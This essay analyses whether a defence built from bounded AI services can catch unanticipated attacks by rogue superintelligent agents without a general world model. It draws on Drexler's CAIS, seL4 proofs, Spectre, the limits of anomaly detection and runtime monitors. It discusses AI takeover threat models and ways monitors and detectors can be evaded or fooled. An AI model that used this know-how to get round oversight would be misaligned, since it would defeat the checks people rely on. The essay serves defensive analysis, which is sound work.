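# Whether Recognizing Unanticipated Attacks Requires a Defender with a General World Model

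## What is the argument that a defender must understand the world?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a proposal for organising very capable artificial intelligence as a large collection of systems, rather than one powerful system that decides what to do. Each system performs a set task for somebody and then stops. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) contrasted CAIS with the scenario made familiar by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the danger comes from a single artificial agent that improves itself, gathers resources and becomes able to override human wishes.

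Drexler thinks somebody will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it, and he wants protective services in place by then. One objection is that a defence made of task-bound services will recognize only the attacks its builders anticipated. Recognizing other attacks seems to require a broad understanding of people, machines and institutions, and a system with that understanding may be the kind of agent the proposal was meant to do without.

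### Services and agents

A service, in Drexler's usage, is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the system does roughly what someone wants, in bounded time and with bounded resources. His standard example is translation, where the system turns one text into another and the task involves nothing beyond the text. The translator may know a great deal of history and chemistry, because texts mention both. But if its developers penalise wasted computation, training directs all of that knowledge towards translation and removes whatever doesn't serve it.

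An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about the outcomes it is aiming at. Worry about agents rests largely on what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would share many subgoals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that a machine aiming to play the best possible game of chess could serve that narrow goal by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that this reasoning holds for goals that concern the future and have indefinite scope. A system whose task ends with the current sentence gains nothing by seizing a data centre, however intelligent it is.

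This is part of what Drexler means when he writes that "agency is optional". He also means that engineers can separate traits that occur together in people. A person learns by acting and carries memories and ambitions from one job to the next, but developers can pool the experience of many systems, train a new one on it, freeze the result and run it with no further learning and no memory of its last task. A different system can design its successor. Drexler argues that the jobs surrounding a service (finding out what users want, configuring a system, monitoring its quality, upgrading it) also have natural limits of scope and duration. If a collection of such services can also build new ones on request, it offers whatever a general agent could, so he sees little practical reason to build the agent. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later synthesis, still describes structured workflows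 that steer superintelligent capabilities without autonomous agents pursuing their own agendas.

Some services are themselves agents with narrow tasks, such as a program that drives a car to the address its passenger picked. Drexler also writes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and he warns that services coupled together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. So it makes sense to treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when its goals last longer, it plans further ahead, and it has more control over what it investigates and does.

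A defender would want several of the services Drexler lists. These are predictive models, fixed functions that take an input and return a forecast. They predict the next state of the world from its present state, an actor's likely move in a given situation, the outcome of an action, and whether people would approve of that outcome. Chained together, they cover much of what a human security analyst does. He holds that such a function can draw on reasoning of any depth and still be a function.

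### The plan for living with hostile agents

The defence plan aims to keep the world physically secure whatever hostile or unaligned agents may want. It does not require anyone to have worked out how to give a superintelligent agent good values, but it does depend on timing. Drexler expects superintelligent services to arrive before superintelligent agents, which would give defenders time to prepare unopposed and with enormous resources. An agent that arrived later would enter a world that already has comparable capabilities, so its intelligence alone would give it no decisive advantage. The plan has four steps.

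1. **Design competition.** Red teams (groups that invent attacks) contend with blue teams (groups that invent defences), both with superintelligent help, long before any real attack. The simulations can tilt the physics in the attackers' favour while giving the defence a huge advantage in quantity, so that the designs which survive have an ample margin of safety. A thorough job would need something close to complete knowledge of what technology permits, at least at the level of designs.
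2. **Early deployment.** Defenders install the resulting security services ahead of need, with more physical and computing resources than the competition showed to be necessary.
3. **Surveillance.** Defenders collect enough information to set reliable upper limits on the dangerous physical capabilities of actors they do not trust.
4. **Physical security measures.** Defenders act to forestall threats. Crude measures might mean harsh interventions or tight limits on the resources anyone may hold, and Drexler presumes that better design would allow milder ones.

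Drexler calls all this an abstract sketch, and it would be unfair to read it as an engineering specification. The surveillance step in particular raises obvious political problems. He returned to security and privacy in July 2024 in "Security without Dystopia: Structured Transparency", part of his essay series *AI Prospects*. Structured transparency means arrangements that let an inspector verify particular facts without seeing everything else. This is easier to accept, but it gives the inspector less information to judge by.

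The difficulty arises in the surveillance step, where the defence must recognize threats. Drexler writes that recognition can draw on "risk-averse generalizations of worst-case red-team strategies". Suppose the red team has found a way to disable a hospital's power supply. The defence then watches for that strategy and a broad class of similar ones, because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm.

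Whether a defence can recognize an unanticipated attack depends on how it groups strategies into classes. If it groups them by method (similar tools, similar steps in a similar order), an attack that uses a different method falls outside the class. Grouping them by effect, so that the class includes anything that would cut the hospital's power, covers new methods. But then the defence has to predict the effects of actions it has never seen, which requires some model of how hospitals and power supplies work. Defining the class so broadly that nearly everything looks like a threat doesn't avoid this requirement, because Drexler asks for limits that are reliable "yet not excessively conservative".

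An unanticipated attack is one whose method lies outside every pattern, rule or threat model that the builders gave the defender. A new copy of a known virus does not qualify. Generalizing from red-team strategies may catch some unanticipated attacks and miss others, and Drexler claims only that the generalizations can inform recognition.

### One trace and two stories

Late on a Friday, an account on a company's network starts reading every file the company has. It compresses and encrypts the files, then sends them to outside storage over the weekend.

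In one version of the story, the company has bought a licence for a backup product and is moving its archive to a new provider, with the files encrypted so that the provider cannot read them. In the other, somebody has stolen the account's password and is taking everything, using encryption to keep the company's own scanners from reading what leaves. The trace, meaning the recorded sequence of actions the defender can observe, is the same in both versions, down to the size of the uploads.

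The theft and the backup differ only in facts that the trace doesn't record: who holds the key, whether a contract with the storage provider exists, whether the person who started the job had the authority to start it, and what the recipient will do with the files. A rule against large encrypted uploads blocks both, and a detector of unusual behaviour flags both, since neither happens on an ordinary weekend.

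Copying files out of a network is a known attack, and a company that fears it can require a signed request before any bulk transfer. Nobody has written an equivalent check for an unanticipated attack, so the defender would have to work out which missing facts matter before it could look for them.

### The objection in five premises

Put in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Some attacks escape every specification. However long the red team works, some harmful method remains outside the patterns, rules and threat models that it produces.
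2. To stop such an attack, a defender must recognize it as an attack.
3. To recognize it as an attack, the defender must judge that it does harm, because it matches nothing on file.
4. To judge harm in an unfamiliar case, the defender needs open-ended models of what the actions will lead to and of what the actor is trying to achieve.
5. A system with such models becomes an agent, and so is no longer a bounded service.

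If all five premises hold, a defence built only from bounded services lets some attacks through, and any defence that stops those attacks contains an agent. Rejecting any one premise is enough to avoid the conclusion. Critics have disputed each premise, though few were responding to the argument in this form.

Someone who believed that testing could be exhaustive would reject premise 1. Drexler comes close to this view when he calls for near-complete knowledge of possible technologies in his design competition, but he does not claim that the search would ever finish. The margin of safety protects against a stronger version of an attack that somebody has already imagined, but it may not protect at all against an attack of a different kind.

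Drexler's plan challenges premise 2 more strongly. The upper limits in its surveillance step are meant to keep attackers from obtaining the means to do damage, and an attacker without those means is harmless even if nobody understands his plans. Drexler also points out that some operating systems already have mathematically proven security guarantees, which hold even against methods nobody has thought of.

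Proponents of anomaly detection reject premise 3. An anomaly is behaviour that is improbable under a model of normal behaviour, whether or not it does any harm, so a detector can find one without assessing harm. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander (2019) summarises the services proposal as including superintelligent anomaly detectors that might detect rogue agents causing trouble, after which other services would plan the response and build the weapons. But as the weekend backup shows, somebody still has to decide which alarms to act on.

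Premise 4 may be wrong if narrow competence can go far enough. In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019), a critic of the services proposal, suggests that a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases without understanding law as people do, and he puts self-driving cars in the same category. A defender might learn to sort harmful traces from harmless ones in the same shallow way. But Ngo's suggestion covers only most cases, and unanticipated attacks are likely to be among the rest.

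Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, considers guardrails, which are outer systems that veto a neural network's harmful outputs. He argues that a guardrail must model how people behave and think, as well as predict physical consequences, because much of the harm that AI does will be to social life. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by considering tasks with few past cases to train on. To plan a defence against nuclear attack, for example, people rely on common sense they have picked up across thousands of other subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such tasks may need fairly complete world models and reasoning across many domains, but insists that the result is still a service.

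If that is right, Drexler nearly accepts premise 4 and mainly disputes premise 5. He points to the translator, which can know any amount about the world and still only translate. Yoshua Bengio takes the same side with his "Scientist AI." As Worden describes it, the system forms hypotheses from evidence, assigns them probabilities, and answers questions about what another system's proposed action would do, but does not act on the world itself.

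Alexander is unsure that understanding can be separated so cleanly from agency. Natural intelligences choose what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek, and he wonders whether machines that make such choices will eventually outperform those that do not. A defender that decides to look up the storage contract before it rules on the weekend upload is already making one. Alexander adds that many readers who disagreed with Drexler pointed him to essays by Gwern Branwen and Eliezer Yudkowsky on why tools tend to turn into agents. Ngo objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The second problem matters especially for a defence because the unified agent may be the attacker.

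### What "world model" means

Premises 4 and 5 both depend on the idea of a world model, a term vague enough to make the argument look stronger than it is. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition. *Business World Model* (2026) traces the idea to several older sources, including the cognitive maps of psychology, the logical world descriptions of early AI planning, and Conant and Ashby's 1970 control theory paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". That title resembles premise 4, since a defender is a kind of regulator, but it doesn't specify how broad the model must be, and some regulators, such as thermostats, need only a very limited one.

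Current uses of the term "world model" divide roughly by what the model produces. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) discusses Fei-Fei Li's division of models into renderers, which generate pixels, simulators, which predict how one state follows another, and planners, which propose actions. It objects that this scheme sorts models by their outputs without specifying what the internal model is. *World Models* calls for a firmer distinction between generative simulators, which produce realistic sensory data, and predictive world models, which forecast future states given an action. A system that makes convincing video can fail to qualify as a predictive world model if nobody can use it to predict what would have happened had someone acted differently.

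The argument is worth making only if premises 4 and 5 both use "world model" in the middle sense, an internal representation that predicts what will happen, including what would happen if someone acted differently. If the term means a renderer, premise 4 fails, because a lifelike film of a server room would not show whose backup is running. If it includes a planner, premise 5 is nearly true by definition, because a planner already proposes what to do.

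Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, expresses the middle sense as a model that estimates p(next state | present state, action), the probability of each possible next state given the present state and an action. A policy, the part of an agent that chooses actions, is a different distribution, π(action | history, task), the probability of each action given the task and what the agent has observed and done so far. Only the policy includes a task, which supports the view that prediction and agency are separable. But Zhu also shows that a single joint distribution over actions and future observations can produce both forecasts and choices, depending on which part one holds fixed. He suggests that language models may learn both in this way, since much of their training text describes people's actions and the results. A developer who tries to build only a predictor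 may therefore build much of a policy too.

World models differ in breadth as well as in kind. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) grades them on three levels: local prediction, simulation good enough to base decisions on, and revision of the model in response to evidence. It applies these levels to physical, digital, social and scientific settings. In the weekend upload, local prediction within the digital setting would forecast that the account will read the next file, which is true in both stories. Predicting what happens if the defender cuts the connection requires simulating the company as well as its network. If the defender learns on Saturday that the storage provider has no record of the customer, the forecast should change. A general world model spans such settings, covering people, institutions, machines and how they affect one another.

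## Can a defender stop new attacks without understanding them?

Security engineers have long stopped attacks that nobody had identified. Their methods cast doubt on the objection's premise 2, that a defender must recognize an attack to stop it, and premise 3, that it must judge harm to recognize an attack. The immune system seems like a natural example, since it fights germs it has never encountered and has no model of their goals.

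### Permission by default denial

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, advised designers to base access decisions on "permission rather than exclusion". They called this principle fail-safe defaults and credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The system refuses all access by default, and its designers list the conditions under which it will grant access. Designers who instead list what to forbid have to anticipate every attack.

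Gaps are also easier to notice in a list of permissions than in a list of prohibitions. When a permission is missing, a legitimate user can't open a file and complains, and somebody fixes the list. A missing prohibition lets an intruder in, and perhaps nobody notices, because ordinary users never try what the list should have forbidden.

The mechanism can be very simple. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a piece of hardware called the descriptor register, which holds two numbers marking the start and extent of the memory a program may use. Whenever the program requests a memory location, the hardware compares the location with these numbers to check that it falls inside the range. This comparison stops an unknown virus as surely as a known one, provided that every request passes through the check and ordinary programs cannot change the numbers.

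The company in the weekend example could apply the same principle by allowing bulk transfers only to destinations on a list. That would stop the theft, but also the backup until somebody added the new provider. The person who maintains the list would then have to judge who is trustworthy, and a thief who steals that person's password could add any destination. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could read a certain file, one must ask whether he has permission, whether he could change the permissions, and whether he could change who may change them. Their principle of least privilege, which gives each program and user only the powers the job requires, limits what a thief gains from any one account but doesn't show which accounts a thief is using.

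Refusing by default is also safe only if the refusal itself does no harm. In a data centre it usually does none, because a rejected request leaves everything as it was. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle* that the principle may no longer be sufficient for cars, planes and other systems in which software controls physical machinery. A brake that ignores an unverified command could cause the accident the check was meant to prevent. Default refusal is even harder to apply to a whole society, because it requires a list of everything that is allowed. A computer's owner can write that list, but nobody could write one for a city, and few people would want to live under it.

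### What a mathematical proof covers

Permission checks run on software, and software has flaws. Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directs it to. Many of the flaws it found were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, since patched. A defender facing such an attacker would want software without flaws.

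In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler called the guarantees of seL4 "mathematically provable, hence unhackable." seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do, then proved, with software that checks every step, that the code never does anything the specification rules out. According to seL4's summary of the proofs, this also rules out whole classes of common error, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted space and lets an attacker overwrite what lies beyond. Even an attacker who is brilliant at exploiting buffer overflows cannot use them against the kernel, because its code contains none.

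*seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray et al., 2013) presents a further proof, about secrets, that covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. Such proofs compare two runs of the system that start out identical except for a secret in one program, conventionally called High. If another program, Low, observes exactly the same thing in both runs, no information about the secret has reached it. The proof covers every sequence of actions available to Low within the mathematical model, including sequences no attacker has yet thought of. This is the strongest argument against premise 2, because the kernel blocks an unanticipated attack without recognizing it.

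But the proof holds only within its model. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true of the rest of the machine. About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and about 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct. The hardware must behave as the model predicts. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could travel, but the developers write, "We know this not to be the case."

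### Timing channels and Spectre

The missing channel is time. A processor is much faster than main memory, so it keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast stores called caches. Programs that take turns on the processor share these caches. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, describe a typical attack called prime-and-probe. A spy program fills the cache with its own data, waits while another program runs, then reads its data back and times each read. A slow read means that the other program pushed that item out of the cache, so the spy learns which part of the cache the other program used. The spy never reads the other program's memory, so the kernel's access checks don't block the attack.

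For a long time the main worry about such channels was a Trojan, a program that holds a secret and deliberately signals it to the spy. Spectre, a family of attacks made public in January 2018, showed that an attacker doesn't need one. Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and starting on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the memory it accessed remain in the cache. An attacker can manipulate the guesses so that an innocent program accesses memory in a pattern that depends on the program's secrets, then recover the pattern by timing memory accesses.

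The seL4 proof still holds, but Spectre undermined the inference from "provable" to "unhackable". *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the original verification has no concept of time, so it cannot support any claim about timing channels.

Defenders had at least partly anticipated timing channels. Butler Lampson described the problem of programs leaking information by unintended routes in 1973, and the kernel's developers explicitly excluded timing. Buckley and colleagues recall that in 2011 those developers thought it infeasible to prove that timing channels were absent. But few defenders foresaw how easily an attacker could get ordinary programs to leak information through timing channels.

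The repair is time protection, which Ge (2018) proposed in *Time Protection* as a counterpart to the memory protection that operating systems already provide. Programs may share hardware whose state affects speed only if the system resets it between them. The kernel divides the larger caches into regions, one for each group of programs. The stores inside the processor core are too small to divide, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches groups. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, which would itself leak information, so the kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed.

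Ge's tests found the method largely effective, with little overhead, but the x86 and Arm chips tested had no instruction for clearing some of their internal state. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff and colleagues (2022) added such an instruction to an open-source processor. According to Buckley and colleagues, the instruction increased the processor's silicon area by 0.4% and took no longer to run than clearing the innermost data cache alone.

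Proving that time protection works raised a problem like the defender's. Chip makers deliberately don't specify how their processors behave internally, so nobody can write down the exact sequence of memory accesses that a program will cause. Buckley and colleagues therefore replaced the exact sequence with a deliberate overestimate of the set of addresses the program might access. If a program reads one entry in a table, for example, the set may include the whole table. They then reasoned about every possible sequence of accesses within the set. As long as the set stays inside the program's own region, it doesn't matter which sequence occurs.

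This is good evidence that a defender can sometimes protect against unknown behaviour without a detailed model of it. A coarse model is enough if its boundary is in the right place. But the result covers only a single processor core and programs that are completely isolated from one another, and it leaves out leaks through heat, power use, radio emissions and sound.

The work is also unfinished. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026), Sison describes ongoing work to add time protection to the kernel's existing proofs. All of this work depends on hardware that can clear and divide its state as required. In *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), Sison reported that the original approach still left more than 685 breakages in those proofs after the team had repaired others. According to the talk's abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), a rethink removed the main cause. Useful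 programs also have to exchange data, and the safe method Sison presented, copying data between separate areas of memory, adds roughly 19% to 34% overhead per page of memory. In *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026), Sillitoe still lists the start-up code as unverified and the verification for multiple cores as in progress.

### Limits on what an actor can do

Proof works for software because software has an exact description. For the physical world, Drexler proposes a looser method, which is to set a reliable upper limit on what an untrusted actor could do. Nuclear inspections already apply this idea to one kind of weapon. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors who can account for all of the material don't have to guess anyone's plans. The limit applies even to bomb designs nobody has thought of, as long as they need the same material.

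Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a related calculation, the work factor, which compares the work needed to defeat a mechanism with the attacker's resources. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That may be plenty if the attacker has to type each guess, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second. They warn that when trying every possibility is hopeless, attackers turn to indirect strategies, such as waiting for a hardware fault or searching for a programming error, and that nobody can reliably estimate how long those will take.

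Physical limits have the same weakness, because restricting a resource restricts only the kinds of damage that require it. A limit on explosives doesn't stop someone from breaking into a dam's control system and opening the floodgates, and a weight limit does little against a virus that multiplies by itself. To set a useful limit, designers must know how resources can be used to cause damage. The less they know, the tighter the limit has to be, and the more ordinary activity it stops. An extreme limit that left untrusted actors with almost nothing would work with hardly any understanding, but the milder measures that Drexler hopes for require more.

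### When someone needs the broad knowledge

The kernel's designers included caches in the timing proof but left out sound and heat, based on their judgment of how processors work, how close attackers can get, and which threats an operating system can address. They applied that knowledge before the kernel ran, and the kernel itself contains none of it. The person who writes a list of permitted destinations and the physicist who works out how much plutonium is dangerous also apply their knowledge in advance.

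This suggests a reply to the objection, which is that defence may require a broad understanding of the world only at design time. People, or bounded design services, could supply that understanding, and a simple mechanism could then handle the defence. This arrangement fits well with Drexler's competition between attackers and defenders. It also greatly reduces how much has to be taken on trust. As seL4's developers point out, a reviewer deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a short list of assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code.

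The history of seL4 supports the reply only in part. The developers published the proof of correct behaviour in 2009 and a proof of confidentiality a few years later. Spectre followed in 2018, and the extension to timing was still under way in 2026. The design work had to resume whenever somebody discovered that an excluded danger mattered. Researchers had to make that discovery because the kernel could not. They studied processors and asked what an attacker could do with them, which takes something close to the broad understanding that the simple mechanism was supposed to make unnecessary.

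An organisation could treat this work as a service, such as a monthly review of assumptions with a fixed budget and a report at the end. So the need for repeated review doesn't refute Drexler, and a very capable service might complete in days a revision that has taken the seL4 team years. But a defence based on proofs will fall behind if nobody with a broad model keeps examining its assumptions. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why this work has no natural end. Preventing all unauthorized use is "a negative kind of requirement", and proving that a system meets it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Proof makes the list of things to anticipate much shorter, but somebody still has to decide what belongs on it.

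### Alarms for the unusual

A defender that cannot block an attack in advance may still be able to detect it. Suppose a detector examines a million events a day, ten of which belong to attacks. It catches 99% of attack events and gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. It would raise about ten true alarms a day (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and about a thousand false ones (999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000), so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be real. If each alarm takes an analyst ten minutes to check, the defender would need about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day to check them all.

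Better detection would hardly help, because catching every attack would add only one true alarm every ten days. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Researchers can miss this difficulty if their test data contain too many anomalies. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) reports that in real settings the chance that a given stretch of data is anomalous is usually only slightly above zero, yet some popular test sets mark more than half of their data as one long anomaly. If half the events in a test were attacks, 99.9% of the alarms from the detector above would be genuine.

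Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. If their mistakes were independent, two detectors with these error rates would produce about one false alarm a day and still catch nearly all the attacks. But these mistakes often have a common cause. The legitimate backup is large, encrypted, sent to a new destination and run at the weekend, so it would set off detectors for all four features.

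A more promising response to alarms is to pause each suspicious transfer and ask a second person to approve it. A thousand short delays among a million events might be acceptable, and nobody would have to distinguish attacks from harmless oddities at high speed. This combines an alarm with what Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege, under which an action requires two keys held by different people. It works best where a pause does no harm and the second person can find out what the first was doing. However, the second person still has to recognize the attack, by calling the storage provider or asking whether the company has signed a contract.

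These calculations all assume that the detector catches 99% of attacks. Nobody can measure that rate in advance for unanticipated attacks, because the builders have no examples to test on. An unfamiliar method can look statistically normal, and the attacker will try to make it look that way.

### Why a perfect model of normal behaviour is not enough

A better statistical model of normal behaviour will not necessarily make attacks stand out. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, for a large family of methods, even a detector with a perfect model of the data's probability distribution will pick different outliers depending on how someone chose to represent the data.

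The reason is that continuous quantities have probability densities, and a density is an amount of probability per unit of something. Changing the units unevenly changes the densities. In one dimension, if z is a new way of writing x, the rule is

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|.

Suppose a company records the sizes of file transfers in megabytes. The probability density is 0.05 per megabyte at 1 MB and 0.002 at 100 MB, so the larger transfer appears 25 times less normal. An analyst might instead record the natural logarithm of the size, z = ln x, as statisticians often do with quantities that vary widely. Since dz/dx = 1/x, each density is multiplied by the size x, giving 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and 0.002 × 100 = 0.2. The larger transfer now appears four times more normal than the smaller one, although the transfers are the same and both descriptions are accurate.

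Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, if each data point is given a score that varies continuously and stays above some positive number, a reversible change of representation can make the densities equal those scores. Someone could therefore choose a representation in which any given attack ranks among the most normal events. They also show that, in two or more dimensions, a reversible change can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

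They also give a less contrived-looking example, an image of almost entirely very dark pixels with white ones scattered among them. People would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the dark pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times as large, which lowers their density to that of the white pixels. A density-based detector accepts both and flags a few dark grey pixels that no human would notice.

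One remedy is to compare the density of normal data with that of a background distribution that describes anomalies. The ratio of the two densities stays the same under any reversible change of representation. But someone has to supply the background distribution, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess at how anomalies are distributed. Builders don't know how unanticipated attacks are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh also cite a related result that no test can tell a known distribution from an unspecified alternative better than chance.

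The theorem is narrower than the paper's title may suggest, because it applies to continuous data. Many security logs record discrete events, whose probabilities don't change when the events are renamed. Even for discrete events, according to the paper, whether an event looks unusual depends on how someone divides the possibilities into categories. The same log entry may be described as "an upload by the backup account," which may be routine, or as "an upload to this address," which has never happened before. The theorem also doesn't show that detectors fail in practice. Detectors work well when engineers choose representations that suit the task, as they often do. Engineers make that choice by knowing what matters, so some of their understanding of the world is built into the detector, in a fixed form that may not suit a new kind of attack.

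### The immune system as a counterexample

The vertebrate immune system seems to work without such builders. It defends the body against viruses that did not exist when the body was born, even though no cell in it has a model of what a virus will do next. If this defense counts as recognizing unanticipated attacks, premise 4 is false as a general claim about defenders.

The immune system recognizes foreign molecules partly by ruling out the body's own. T cells, which help direct the immune response, develop receptors with largely random shapes. In the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, most T cells whose receptors bind strongly to the body's own molecules die. The survivors go out into the body, where anything they bind to is likely to be foreign.

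Stephanie Forrest and three colleagues turned this process into an algorithm in "Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer" (1994). Their negative selection algorithm cuts the data it protects into short strings of equal length, which together count as "self". It then generates random strings and throws away any that match self. Two strings match if they agree on a set number of adjacent positions, so each surviving string, or detector, can match many possible intruders. If a detector later matches something in the data, the data have changed, and the algorithm can detect this without a list of viruses or a definition of a virus.

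If each detector has a 1% chance of matching a random string, about 230 independent detectors will catch a random change 90% of the time. Finding these detectors is harder, because they must match nothing in self. With 500 strings in self, only about one random candidate in 150 survives, so the algorithm must generate about 35,000 candidates to get 230 detectors. With 1,000 strings, it needs more than five million. Later researchers found faster ways to construct detectors, but also a limit that more computing cannot remove.

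Patrik D'haeseleer, Forrest and Paul Helman showed in 1996 that some foreign strings, which they called holes, have no possible detector. Suppose self consists of 0111 and 1110, and two strings match if they agree in two adjacent positions. The foreign string 0110 is then a hole because it consists entirely of normal fragments. It begins with 01, as 0111 does, ends with 10, as 1110 does, and has the same middle pair, 11, as both. Any detector that matches 0110 must therefore also match a self string, so the algorithm will already have discarded that detector.

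The weekend theft is similar. On ordinary days, the company's staff also read, compress and encrypt files and send data to outside storage, so a detector that looks only at short fragments of activity will find nothing foreign in the theft. Requiring matches over longer fragments closes holes, but each detector then covers fewer strings, so the system needs many more detectors. Self also changes. When the company installs new software, the detectors treat the resulting normal activity as foreign.

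Bodies change too, which is one reason the immunologist Polly Matzinger doubted that the immune system works mainly by separating self from foreign. "Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family" (1994) points out that a mother doesn't usually reject her foetus, and that people tolerate new substances in their bodies at puberty. Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds chiefly to danger, which it detects through signals from injured cells or cells that die abnormally. A T cell that meets its target without such a signal tends to become inactive. Immunologists still argue over how much her theory explains, and a rival theory from Charles Janeway gives the leading role to molecules that many microbes share and animal cells lack.

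Danger theory suggests that a defender could watch for damage instead of unusual behavior. Corrupted files and failing power supplies are signs of trouble whatever method an attacker uses, and a harmless backup causes neither. But many attacks cause no such damage. An attacker who copies a company's files over a weekend, for example, leaves the originals intact. Saltzer and Schroeder considered relying on evidence of a break-in, which they called compromise recording, and compared it to a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers but will wreck the cabinet, so the owner will know. They found the approach rare in computing because a theft usually leaves no physical damage and a clever intruder can undo the logical damage, including the record of the break-in.

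The immune system also makes serious mistakes. In type 1 diabetes, it destroys the cells that produce insulin. In rheumatic fever, the immune response to a streptococcal infection can also injure the heart, because some of these bacteria carry proteins that resemble proteins in the human heart. An intelligent attacker could exploit this sort of error. If a defence cuts off any system that shows signs of damage, an attacker who fakes those signs at a hospital can make the defence cut off the hospital.

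The immune response that adapts to a new germ also takes time to build up, usually a week or more, and the germ does damage throughout. A body can usually survive this because it can replace most of the cells it loses. The losses were far greater during the hundreds of millions of years in which natural selection shaped the immune system, when countless animals died because their defences failed. Natural selection understands nothing, so the immune system is a case of broad protection without a broad model at any stage, including the design stage. But it depended on there being enough animals for the process to continue despite those deaths.

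A society can stop some attacks as a body stops some infections, by responding to early damage without having predicted the attack. When a new kind of fraud appears, the first victims lose money, and banks trace the losses to their source and then protect everyone else. An engineered pandemic or a coordinated failure of power grids might do most of its harm before any response took effect, so a defender has to judge what an action will lead to while there is still time to stop it.

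## Does judging an action harmful require a model of its consequences?

Examples like the weekend theft and the weekend backup, which leave the same trace, are easy to invent. Premise 4 of the objection makes a general claim, that judging harm in an unfamiliar case requires open-ended models of consequences and of intent. The claim about consequences is independent of the claim about intent, and computer scientists and statisticians have proved several results that bear on it.

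### What a monitor can learn from a single run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems work this way. The monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

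One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block any attempt to send.

Schneider proved that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if whether a run of the program breaks it depends on that run alone, and if every violation happens at a definite step, after which no later step can undo it. In the proof, the monitor observes only one run, so its decision cannot depend on any other. It cannot see future steps, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps would have made the run acceptable. It must also reach its decision after finitely many steps. So if a run σ breaks the rule, there must be some step i such that the first i steps of σ already break it, as does every run that begins with those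 steps.

Many security rules do not meet these conditions. A program never breaks the rule "no user waits forever" at a definite point, since any wait might still end. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor that works by stopping programs cannot stop time from passing, so it cannot enforce this rule either. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's analysis to allow for events that a monitor can observe but cannot prevent.

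Monitors cannot enforce secrecy directly, for another reason. Whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different, and a monitor cannot determine that from a single run. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file. That rule stops leaks whatever their purpose, but it also blocks every harmless message sent after a file is read, including the company's backup. Schneider points out that, at the extreme, the stricter rule allows no runs at all.

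To block less, a defender therefore needs information from outside the trace. The theorem doesn't show that this information has to be broad. Schneider excluded compilers and theorem provers, which analyse a program's code to work out everything it could do. He left open how much more such tools could enforce.

Schneider also warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and some hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. An unanticipated attack may well use one that the builders missed.

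### Rules that compare several runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) presents a general theory of rules like secrecy. A hyperproperty allows or forbids a whole system, treated as the set of all its possible runs, whereas an ordinary rule allows or forbids individual runs.

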